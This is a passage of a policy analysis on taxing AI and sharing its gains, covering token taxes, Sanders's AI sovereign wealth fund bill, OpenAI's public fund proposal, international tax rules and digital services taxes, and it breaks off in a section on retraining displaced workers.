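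Better taxes on capital income would matter a good deal for the federal budget. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a model in which AI reduces future federal debt most when workers lose their jobs and the savings go to people at the top. Even in the most optimistic scenario, debt rises from 101 percent of GDP today to about 126 percent in 2056, partly because the government taxes capital income lightly.

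### Taxing what businesses buy

Most economists would object to Casar's bill because it taxes a business input. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes only on sales to final users, not on sales to businesses. One reason is that a tax on inputs can build up along a supply chain. Suppose a developer charges a software firm $50 for tokens, and the software firm sells a law firm a contract-checking service for $100. If both sellers pay 3 percent of their sales, the government collects $4.50. If one company made both the model and the service, the government would collect only $3 on the same $100 sale. The tax would favour large companies that do everything themselves, even where a small one did part of the job better.

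Exempting businesses solves this problem, but it also removes the tax from nearly all the AI that replaces workers. Under Korinek and Lockwood's rule, a student who asks a chatbot about her homework pays the tax because she is a final user. An insurer that buys software instead of hiring a clerk is exempt, though its customers may pay a general tax on their policies. The rule makes sense if the only purpose is to raise money without distorting what firms buy, but not if the aim is to slow the replacement of workers.

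Casar replied in his interview that AI use grows with unemployment, while corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. That is a reason to expect a tax on AI use to raise money when displaced workers need it, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the tax is inefficient. To answer that, he would need to show that firms automate too much without a tax. Beraja and Zorzi's argument about workers who can't borrow would help him do so, but he doesn't use it.

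AI providers would legally owe the tax, but their customers may bear much of it. Several companies sell similar models, some below cost, so they have little profit with which to absorb the tax. A provider with a unique product would absorb more of it, because it would already be charging as much as its customers would accept.

Companies could also avoid the tax by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so there is no sale to tax. Cuban would exempt these models. Casar's bill would tax the company that runs the model, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Suppose a bank processes 2 trillion tokens a year on its own servers, and a commercial provider would charge 50 cents per million. The tokens would be worth $1 million and the tax would be $20,000. To collect this small sum, a tax inspector would have to prove that the bank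 was saving on staff rather than, for example, answering customers faster. That would be difficult to prove if the bank had not hired ten people it would otherwise have hired. Without a rule like Casar's, however, a high token tax would push large employers towards free models.

### Whether to wait for the harm

Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation said in Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized", and he prefers tax reforms that would be sound whatever happens with AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that tax policy should stay flexible because AI replaces some workers and helps others in ways nobody can predict.

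Casar would rather prepare unnecessarily for a crisis than be unprepared for one. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports his bill, adds that the tax will raise little if the predictions are wrong. This is only partly true, because the bill taxes sales of AI, not job losses. A tool that made every worker more productive and displaced nobody could still bring in billions. The low starting rate is a better defence of the bill, since it limits the damage if the critics are right and gives the Treasury time to learn how to measure tokens before it needs to raise the rate.

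Introducing a tax early has political as well as economic drawbacks. Taxpayers who see money going into a fund for a crisis that hasn't happened may ask for it back. But AI companies will have more money for lobbying each year, and Casar says they are already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections.

### Voters and the new Congress

Polls have found majority support for taxing AI, although groups with a position on the issue paid for some of them. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for Project 270 in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69 percent of working-class voters wanted to tax "large corporations that replace workers with AI" and spend the money on workers. The June question paired an unpopular target with a popular use for the money,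 and support might be lower if it also mentioned higher prices or losing business to China. Neither survey covered all American voters.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027 in the November 2026 elections. Wyden is in line to lead the Senate Finance Committee, and Democrats will also run the two House committees that received Casar's bill. PRIA lists no votes on the bill, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new term begins. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, but they could expect hearings and perhaps a vote.

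President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would need the president's signature. An override would need Republican votes, and Republicans are divided on a tax. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI down or send it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the idea of taxing the companies "not bad". In June, Trump talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public", which sounded more like a deal with their executives than a tax.

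States don't need the president's agreement to tax AI. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), local voters rejected data centres in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in November. Those measures would restrict construction but contain no provisions for displaced workers. Still, a state that wants to tax AI soon will probably start with data centres, as Virginia did, because it can measure their electricity use and they can't move once built.

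## Public ownership of AI companies and dividends to citizens

A public stake in an AI company can be worth a great deal before the company makes a profit, when a profit tax would raise nothing, and unlike a sales tax, it doesn't add to the company's losses. OpenAI was still losing money in June 2026, when it was worth $850 billion according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A 10% public stake would have been worth $85 billion.

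The economist Dean Baker has argued that a profit tax works rather like a share in the company, as Avi-Yonah (2026) recounts in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* The US government takes 21 percent of profits and bears part of the losses, because companies can deduct them from later profits. Baker would replace the tax with a government stake of 21 percent in each company. A company could then no longer report large profits to its shareholders and small ones to the tax office, because the government would be a shareholder.

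Unlike a tax, shares usually carry votes, and they bring in no cash until the company pays a dividend or the government sells some of them.

### Sanders's bill

The largest proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It draws on the work of Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who think people are owed a share because AI learned from the public's data. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations.

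Each company would have to give half of its ownership to a public fund, in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones, so each old share would represent half as much of the company. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any that give founders extra votes. If a company handed over too few shares, the penalty would raise the fund's stake to 60 percent.

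Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would first have to split off their AI business, and the fund would own half of only that part. The bill allows 90 days for the split, whereas the break-up of the telephone company AT&T took about two years after the company agreed to it.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority, and it could pass its own proposals with very little support from other shareholders. It would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

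Under the bill, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, since President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 even though the law protecting them has the same wording.

The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. It doesn't guarantee anyone a direct payment, because Congress would have to approve the spending and decide how to divide it.

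### What each person would get

Suppose the fund owned half of Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.75 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. That half would be worth $875 billion, or about $2,600 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, each person would receive about $100 a year.

| Companies | Total value | Public half, per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
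|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $2,600 | $100 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.6 trillion | $3,800 | $150 |
| All companies the bill covers | $14 trillion | $20,600 | $820 |

The last row uses an estimate from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would hold $7 trillion at June's share prices. The total is so much larger because the bill also covers chip designers such as Nvidia, whose value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, and the AI businesses of the big technology companies. Nobody knows what those businesses would be worth on their own, and prices have moved since June. Each $1 trillion added to the companies' total value raises the yearly payment by about $60. Sanders promises more than $1,000 a person because he assumes a 5 percent payout, but that would use all the money the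 bill lets Congress spend, leaving nothing for health care or housing.

The source of the cash is also unclear. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Companies pay dividends equally on every share, so they would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion on its half. That is nearly ten times what Nvidia earned in the year to January 2025, and several of the other companies have no profits.

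Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Avi-Yonah doubts this rule can last, because AI companies rarely pay dividends. If the fund sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 25 percent in about 13 years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence, which seems inconsistent with that decline.

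The law itself would probably lower share prices too, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors may put other goals ahead of profit.

### The cost of raising new money

Whenever a covered company issued shares to investors or employees, Sanders's tax would require it to give the fund the same number for free, although he calls the tax a one-time levy.

Suppose the fund and private shareholders each own half of a company worth $200 billion. The company raises $20 billion from new investors and builds a data centre worth $20 billion, so it is now worth $220 billion. The fund still owns half, or $110 billion, and the new investors own $20 billion, which leaves the original shareholders with $90 billion. They have lost $10 billion even though the data centre is worth what it cost. They would break even only if it were worth $40 billion.

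A 50 percent cash-flow tax also gives the government half the proceeds of an investment, but under that tax the government pays half the cost, while here it pays none. Companies could avoid the problem by borrowing or reinvesting their profits, which is much easier for Nvidia than for a developer that is losing money.

The threshold would also cause trouble. If a company with AI sales of $199 million is worth $4 billion, its owners could lose $2 billion of that by winning one more large customer.

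### OpenAI's public wealth fund

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI proposed a public fund on 6 April 2026. The fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI and pay the returns directly to them. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it could buy shares in companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The Decoder points out that OpenAI did not specify who would pay for the shares. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

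Sam Altman had made a more definite proposal five years earlier, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He suggested that large companies give 2.5 percent of their market value to a national fund every year, in shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Altman met Sanders after Sanders announced his plan, and agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not half. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested a 5 percent stake from each leading AI company (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

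A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion at the company's June valuation, or $125 for each American. An annual payout of 4 percent would give each person $5 a year.

A voluntary deal would avoid a court battle, but critics ask what the companies would get in return. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call such deals "another form of corruption". They expect the government to receive non-voting shares, under terms that a later administration could cancel.

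### Giving people the shares themselves

Sanders and OpenAI each propose a fund that would hold assets on everyone's behalf, whereas universal basic capital gives each person their own holding. The United States already has a small version of universal basic capital. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account, called a Trump account, for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Axios reports that OpenAI's shares could go into these accounts.

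A personal holding is harder for a future Congress to spend on something else. But if people can sell their shares, many of the poorest will, and ownership will become concentrated again. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, and many people sold theirs for very little to buyers who went on to control whole companies. Growiec and colleagues assume that nobody can sell, which is why universal basic capital permanently narrows ownership gaps in their model. But under that rule, a clerk who lost her job could not sell her shares to pay the rent, and she would get nothing from them until the companies paid dividends.

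### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. The state puts at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them in shares, bonds and property around the world. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the assets of Alaska's fund at more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each Alaskan. That is nearly six times what Sanders's fund would hold for each American, yet Alaska's 2025 payment was no larger than the one he promises. Alaska spends most of what it draws from the fund on public services, and its legislature argues every year about how to divide the money between services and dividends. Congress would also be tempted to spend the money on services instead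 of dividends.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether Alaska's dividend leads people to stop working by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less while spending from the dividend created jobs for others. The result suggests that payments of one or two thousand dollars a year don't reduce overall employment, but it doesn't show how people would respond to payments large enough to live on.

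Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns large parts of the oil fields itself, and puts the money into a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025. The fund invests only abroad and holds small stakes in thousands of companies. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year on average, roughly the return it expects after inflation. That money goes into the ordinary budget rather than to citizens as cheques.

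The libertarian analyst Tad DeHaven objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, while AI companies belong to private investors, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. An AI developer can also take its staff and software with it if it leaves, whereas an oil company has to leave the oil in the ground. The Alaskan and Norwegian funds exist to turn a single risky source of income into a wide range of investments, but Sanders's fund would start with all its holdings in one industry.

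### A promise made before the profits

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large relative to the world economy. For example, a company that promised half of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, would owe $400 billion on a profit of $2 trillion. It would owe nothing unless its profit passed that threshold, which no company has come close to doing.

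The idea is clever because of its timing. A company that makes the promise while such profits are unlikely gains goodwill at once and at little cost, whereas the same promise would be very expensive for its shareholders once the profits are in sight.

No AI company is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest backers, and promised everything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. It abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares instead. That stake is worth a great deal, but it would bring in much less than the original promise if profits became extreme. Such a promise therefore has to be one the company can't renegotiate later.

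### Could the government legally take the shares?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax payable in shares is still a tax. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed its oyster beds.

The precedent helps, but Maryland asked only for a tenth of the oyster companies' empty shells, while this bill would take half of the AI companies and seats on their boards. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide some property taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. That is presumably why the bill describes its tax as an excise on AI activity. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thinks companies or shareholders could challenge the law in court, according to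 IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would generally still treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed and it kept at least a quarter of its staff, assets or income in the United States. Those rules could retain existing companies, but they would not stop founders from starting new ones abroad.

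### Owner and regulator

DeHaven worries most that the government, which already buys from AI companies, investigates them and can sue them, could not stay neutral if it also owned them. Axios notes that even a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in deciding whether to limit a model's release. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the state would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids only bailouts that use the fund's own money, so Congress could still use other revenue to rescue a company.

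Owning half of every AI company would also give the fund a financial reason to limit competition among them. If a price war cost the companies $10 billion in profit, the fund would lose $5 billion, even though the public would gain as customers. The bill bars the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when every public director has the same instructions.

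Some supporters see influence over AI companies as the purpose of public ownership. Avi-Yonah criticises the original proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for giving the public only limited governance rights, and would prefer a "golden share", which lets a government veto major decisions. He also warns that voters may blame a government that owns part of an AI company for any harm AI does. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Non-voting shares would remove much of the conflict of interest, but also the public's say in company decisions, so they are better suited to raising money than to giving the public control.

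### If AI shares fall

Sanders says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. Although the government would have paid nothing for its shares, people who had come to rely on the payments would lose income. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, fell by 78 percent between 2000 and 2002. A fall of that size would cut a yearly payment of $820 to about $180.

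Publicly owned shares in AI companies could work as insurance against losing one's job to AI, because they may be worth far more than today if AI replaces millions of workers. If AI disappoints, it will probably displace fewer people, and the public will need the money less. Spreading the money across other industries would weaken that insurance.

The reply fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low, because the gains would then go to the companies that use AI or to their customers. A broadly diversified fund would do better in that case, which is the strongest reason to prefer OpenAI's broader version.

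A government could build such a fund by buying shares on the market, as Norway does. This would give nobody grounds to sue and no company a reason to leave. With a small stake in each of thousands of companies, the government would be less tempted to protect any one of them. But it would have to pay the full market price, which already includes the profits investors expect from AI. If the United States invested $100 billion a year and earned 5 percent after inflation, it would have about $6.6 trillion after thirty years. A 4 percent payout would then give each of 340 million people about $780 a year, slightly less than Sanders's fund could, on paper, pay at the start.

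## Which country can collect the tax

The public funds proposed in Washington would pay Americans, but AI also displaces workers in countries that have no large AI company to tax or own.

Suppose a call centre in Manila charges a British retailer $15,000 a year for each agent who answers customers' calls. A Californian company then sells the retailer software that does one agent's work for $5,000 a year. The software costs $2,000 to run, and the company pays another $2,500 to its Irish subsidiary, which holds the patents.

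| Country | What happens there | Effect on yearly tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | An agent loses a job that paid $7,000 | Loses perhaps $1,000 in wage taxes, and some sales tax |
| Ireland | The subsidiary receives $2,500 | Gains $375 at 15 percent |
| United States | The software company keeps a profit of $500 | Gains $105 at 21 percent |
| United Kingdom | The retailer saves $10,000 | Gains up to $2,500 at 25 percent |

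Britain gains the most in this example, at least until competition forces the retailer to cut its prices. The Philippines has to support the agent, but it has no right to tax any of the new profit.

### Where countries can tax profit

Under treaty rules that date from 1928, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, explains that this test was reasonable when a company needed staff and buildings to serve a market. A company can now sell software to a whole country without either.

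Treaties give countries more freedom to tax royalties, which are payments for using a patent or other intellectual property. A government can collect a withholding tax, which the customer deducts from the payment and sends to the tax office. But many treaties cap or abolish this tax, and a company can often describe a payment for AI as a service fee instead of a royalty.

Companies can also choose where their patents earn money. A parent company might sell the rights to a new AI model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country before anyone knows how valuable the model is. The subsidiary then charges the rest of the group for using it, which reduces the group's taxable profit in other countries. The law requires related companies to charge each other the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but developers rarely sell the full rights to their best models to outsiders, so tax officials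 have few comparable sales to check the price against. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens.

### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. If the Irish subsidiary were instead in a country with a 5 percent tax, it would pay $125 on its $2,500, and the minimum tax would add $250. The low-tax country can collect the $250. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

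In June 2025, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the parts of the global minimum tax that other countries collect. In return, Congress dropped a plan to raise taxes on investors from countries it considered unfair to American companies. The wider group of countries behind the minimum tax accepted the exemption in January 2026. A low-tax country can still top up its own tax on an American group's subsidiary. The United States also has its own minimum tax of about 14 percent on foreign profits, but it applies to a group's average across all countries, so heavily taxed profits in one country can offset lightly taxed profits in another.

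The minimum tax makes havens less attractive, but it gives the Philippines no claim on the software company's profit, with or without the American exemption. The extra money goes mainly to countries where companies report their profits or have their headquarters.

### Why sales taxes reach foreign sellers

A sales tax avoids most of these problems, because officials need to know only what a customer paid and where the customer is, not which subsidiary earned the profit. Most countries have a value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers ultimately pay. Foreign sellers can register online to pay it, app stores can collect it for them, and business customers can report it themselves. The Philippines has charged 12 percent VAT on foreign digital services since June 2025, according to VATupdate (2025).

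Hebous and colleagues conclude that VAT is the least distorting way to tax imported digital services. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation also recommends extending VAT to digital services that it doesn't yet cover, rather than creating a new tax on AI.

However, businesses can usually reclaim the VAT they pay on supplies. Like a token tax that exempts businesses, VAT would therefore collect nothing on the software that replaced the agent.

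### Digital services taxes

Some governments also want a share of foreign technology companies' profits. They use digital services taxes, which apply to a large company's revenue from certain online activities in a country, even if the company has no office there. The rates below come from the Tax Foundation's April 2026 survey. The revenue figures come from *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* by CCIA, a technology industry group that opposes these taxes but relies mostly on official data.

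| Country | Rate | Main activities taxed | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | Search engines, social media, marketplaces | $1.25 billion |
| France | 3% | Advertising, online platforms | $875 million (estimate) |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, online platforms, user data | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | Advertising, user data | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | Online advertising | $155 million |

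Together these taxes raised about $3.5 billion. The British tax provides roughly 0.1 percent of the country's tax revenue. Turkey cut its rate from 7.5 to 5 percent in 2026 and will cut it to 2.5 percent in 2027. Poland has proposed a 3 percent tax from which companies could subtract the corporate income tax they owe.

No government appears to have extended a digital services tax to sales of AI services. AI companies may still owe the tax on activities it already covers, such as adverts shown in a chatbot. In September 2026, more than twenty British campaign groups asked their government to include AI companies in its tax, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). Britain charges 2 percent on revenue above £25 million, so a developer with £1 billion of British sales would owe £19.5 million if the tax covered them.

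### Who ends up paying

Governments present these taxes as a charge on American technology companies. Whether the companies bear them depends partly on what it costs to serve one more customer. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* gives the example of a social network that can show another advert at almost no cost. The price that brings in the most revenue before a 2 percent tax also brings in the most after it, so the network has no reason to charge more.

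This changes when each sale has a cost. If serving a customer costs c and the government takes a share t of revenue, the seller does best to set its price as if the cost were:

c / (1 − t)

If a sale costs the seller nothing, a 3 percent tax on revenue doesn't change the price it charges. If the sale costs $60, the seller sets its price as if the cost were $61.86. Competing sellers would eventually pass on the full $1.86, while a monopolist would absorb some of it. Every answer from an AI model requires expensive chips and electricity, so AI customers would probably bear more of the tax than a social network's advertisers would.

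The best evidence comes from Amazon's marketplace. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) found that in most countries Amazon raised its seller fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. A 2025 version of the study estimated a fee increase of about half the tax, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The taxes don't seem to reduce trade for long. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (Mitikj and Stojkoski, 2026) found that imports of digital products fell by 8 to 10 percent shortly after a country introduced the tax, but the fall had disappeared two years later.

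### American retaliation

The United States considers digital services taxes discriminatory because their revenue thresholds exempt most local companies. In early 2025, President Trump ordered officials to renew earlier investigations that could lead to tariffs. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August, he threatened countries that kept such taxes with higher tariffs and limits on chip exports.

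On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He made the threat a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the EU did not back down, as Stan reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026).

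Trump may not be able to carry out the threat immediately. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Other trade laws generally require an investigation first. But even a much smaller tariff could cost a country more than its digital services tax raises. Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year, more than sixty times what the tax raises. Tax Justice UK's letter cites reports that the British government is willing to discuss American concerns.

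### A simulation of a country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) examines what a country could still tax if AI did most office work. The model simulates 2,000 households, a government, firms and the rest of the world over 600 periods, and every payment in it is someone else's income. Robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over office work. The AI's owner charges more than the AI costs to provide, and this excess, or rent, comes to about 13 percent of national output.

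How much tax a country can collect depends on how much of the AI foreigners own. If residents own it, as in the United States, the rent stays in the country and makes wealth less equal, but the government can tax it through an ordinary wealth tax. If foreigners own it, as Wossnig assumes for Britain, the rent leaves the country as a licence fee. Firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so the corporate tax collects almost nothing.

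| Policy when foreigners own the AI | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax only | 0% | 69% |
| 15 percent tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10 percent levy on the value of AI services | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30 percent withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Foreign ownership rises because the AI's owner uses its income to buy the country's companies. Only the levy and the withholding tax collect much of the rent. The levy raises the same amount whether all or only a fifth of the AI's servers are in Britain, because it depends on where the customers are. But it loses revenue if the owner can report the income elsewhere. With all the main taxes in place, profit shifting reduces revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output.

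Much of this ranking follows from the assumptions. The corporate tax has to fail in a model where the whole rent leaves the country as a deductible fee, and moving servers can't affect a levy that depends on customers. The model is more useful for showing what a tax on AI would have to be based on than for predicting how much it would raise.

The size of the rent is also an assumption. Leading AI developers were still losing money when Wossnig wrote the paper, and competition from free models could eliminate the rent before anyone taxed it. The 69 percent figure for foreign ownership assumes that the owner spends its income only on British assets. If the owner bought British goods instead, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, although output would be about 30 percent lower.

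In a version of the model where the AI company offers less in response to the taxes, output falls to 78 percent of its untaxed level. Wossnig calls the size of this loss illustrative. The model leaves out recessions, tax treaties, American retaliation and most of what consumers gain from cheaper goods.

### What moves when one country raises a tax

Payments between countries respond strongly to tax. Liu, Klemm and Lal (2025) studied withholding taxes from 2005 to 2021 in *Shaping Services Trade*. Their estimates imply that raising the tax by one percentage point reduces royalty payments by about 4 percent and payments for technical services by about 1 percent.

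Suppose a country's firms pay $100 million a year in royalties, and its government raises the withholding tax from 10 to 15 percent. Payments fall to about $82 million, and revenue rises from $10 million to $12.3 million instead of $15 million. If royalties responded the same way at higher rates, revenue would peak at a rate of 25 percent, below the 30 percent in Wossnig's simulation. The government may recover some of the shortfall, because firms that pay fewer royalties abroad have more taxable profit at home.

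Reported profits are less sensitive to tax rates. Wossnig uses an estimate that they fall by about 0.8 percent for each percentage point that a country's tax rate rises relative to rates elsewhere. A country that raised its rate by 10 points would therefore lose roughly 8 percent of its tax base but still collect more tax.

Neither estimate shows to what extent data centres would move. The buildings last 15 to 30 years, but the most advanced chips inside them become outdated in two or three. A new tax would therefore have little immediate effect on existing centres, but it could lead companies to install their next chips abroad, if they could find enough electricity there.

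Governments also compete to attract data centres. India has given companies that use Indian data centres a 21-year tax holiday. *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that J. B. Mohapatra, a former head of India's direct tax board, sees a contradiction between this policy and taxing AI to support displaced workers.

### Agreements to share the tax

The most detailed plan for sharing taxes on profits is Pillar One, which countries negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would cover companies with revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 percent of revenue. Countries would divide the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that 10 percent according to where the customers are.

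Suppose an AI company has revenue of $100 billion and a profit of $40 billion. Its profit above 10 percent of revenue is $30 billion, and countries would share the right to tax a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion. If half a percent of its sales were in the Philippines, that country could tax $37.5 million, which would bring in about $9 million at a 25 percent rate.

Pillar One has stalled, and even if countries adopted it, it would cover fewer than 100 companies and less than 2 percent of global profits, according to Hebous and colleagues. It would also exclude AI companies that make no profit.

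Many developing countries prefer to negotiate through the United Nations. Article 12B of the UN's model treaty lets a country tax income from automated digital services even if the provider has no permanent establishment there, but it applies only between countries that include it in their own treaties. UN members are also negotiating a broader tax convention, which they aim to finish in 2027. *Taxation of digital services* (Rawal, 2026) presents the convention as a possible solution now that Pillar One seems unlikely to succeed. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, walked out of the talks in February 2025.

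Tax Justice UK's letter supports unitary taxation, which would treat a multinational as one company and use a formula to divide its profit among countries according to where it does business. If the formula was based on employee numbers, a country's share would shrink as software replaced workers there. If it was based on sales, the Philippines would receive very little from software sold to a British retailer.

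### Countries that sell services abroad

Every tax based on where customers are has a drawback for the Philippines and India, because the revenue goes to the customers' country even when the jobs were lost elsewhere. A British levy on AI, for example, would raise money for Britain from software that replaced workers in Manila. Britain, the country Wossnig considers, at least has the customers, but a country that exports services may have neither the software's customers nor its owners.

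India is in a stronger position than the Philippines because it has far more potential AI users at home. But it abolished its 6 percent levy on foreign companies' online advertising revenue in April 2025, during trade negotiations with the United States.

Tariffs on digital products are a new option, because a worldwide ban on them lapsed in March 2026. No country had introduced one when Mitikj and Stojkoski wrote their paper. They estimate that adding such tariffs to existing digital taxes would have increased worldwide revenue in 2024 from $2.7 billion to $6.9 billion, with much of the tariff revenue going to Brazil, India and Mexico. These are small sums for countries of that size, and the tariffs would still apply only to what each country's own residents buy.

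The Philippines would keep more of its tax base if Manila's call centres adopted AI themselves and kept their foreign clients. It could then tax their profits and the remaining staff's wages, and perhaps withhold tax on the call centres' payments to the Californian company. But if the withholding tax were too high, the British retailer would have a reason to buy the software directly.

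## What the revenue would pay for

The investor Mark Cuban expected his proposed token tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. How many people that could help depends on how the government spends it. The costs in the table come from American programmes and trials, except the cost of a public job, which is assumed to be $40,000 in salary plus $10,000 for benefits, tools and supervision.

| Use | Cost per person | People helped by $10 billion |
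|---|---|---|
| Two years of retraining, with benefits | $50,000 | 200,000 |
| Wage insurance | $5,600 | 1.8 million |
| A public job for one year | $50,000 | 200,000 |
| $1,000 a month for one year | $12,000 | 830,000 |

For comparison, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs for any reason between 2023 and 2025. But these programmes reach different people, and some have worked much better than others.

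### Retraining

From 1962 to 2022, the US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) programme paid for training for people who lost their jobs because of imports, and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained. Experts called it a failure for decades, but members of Congress and AI companies now point to it as a model, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026).

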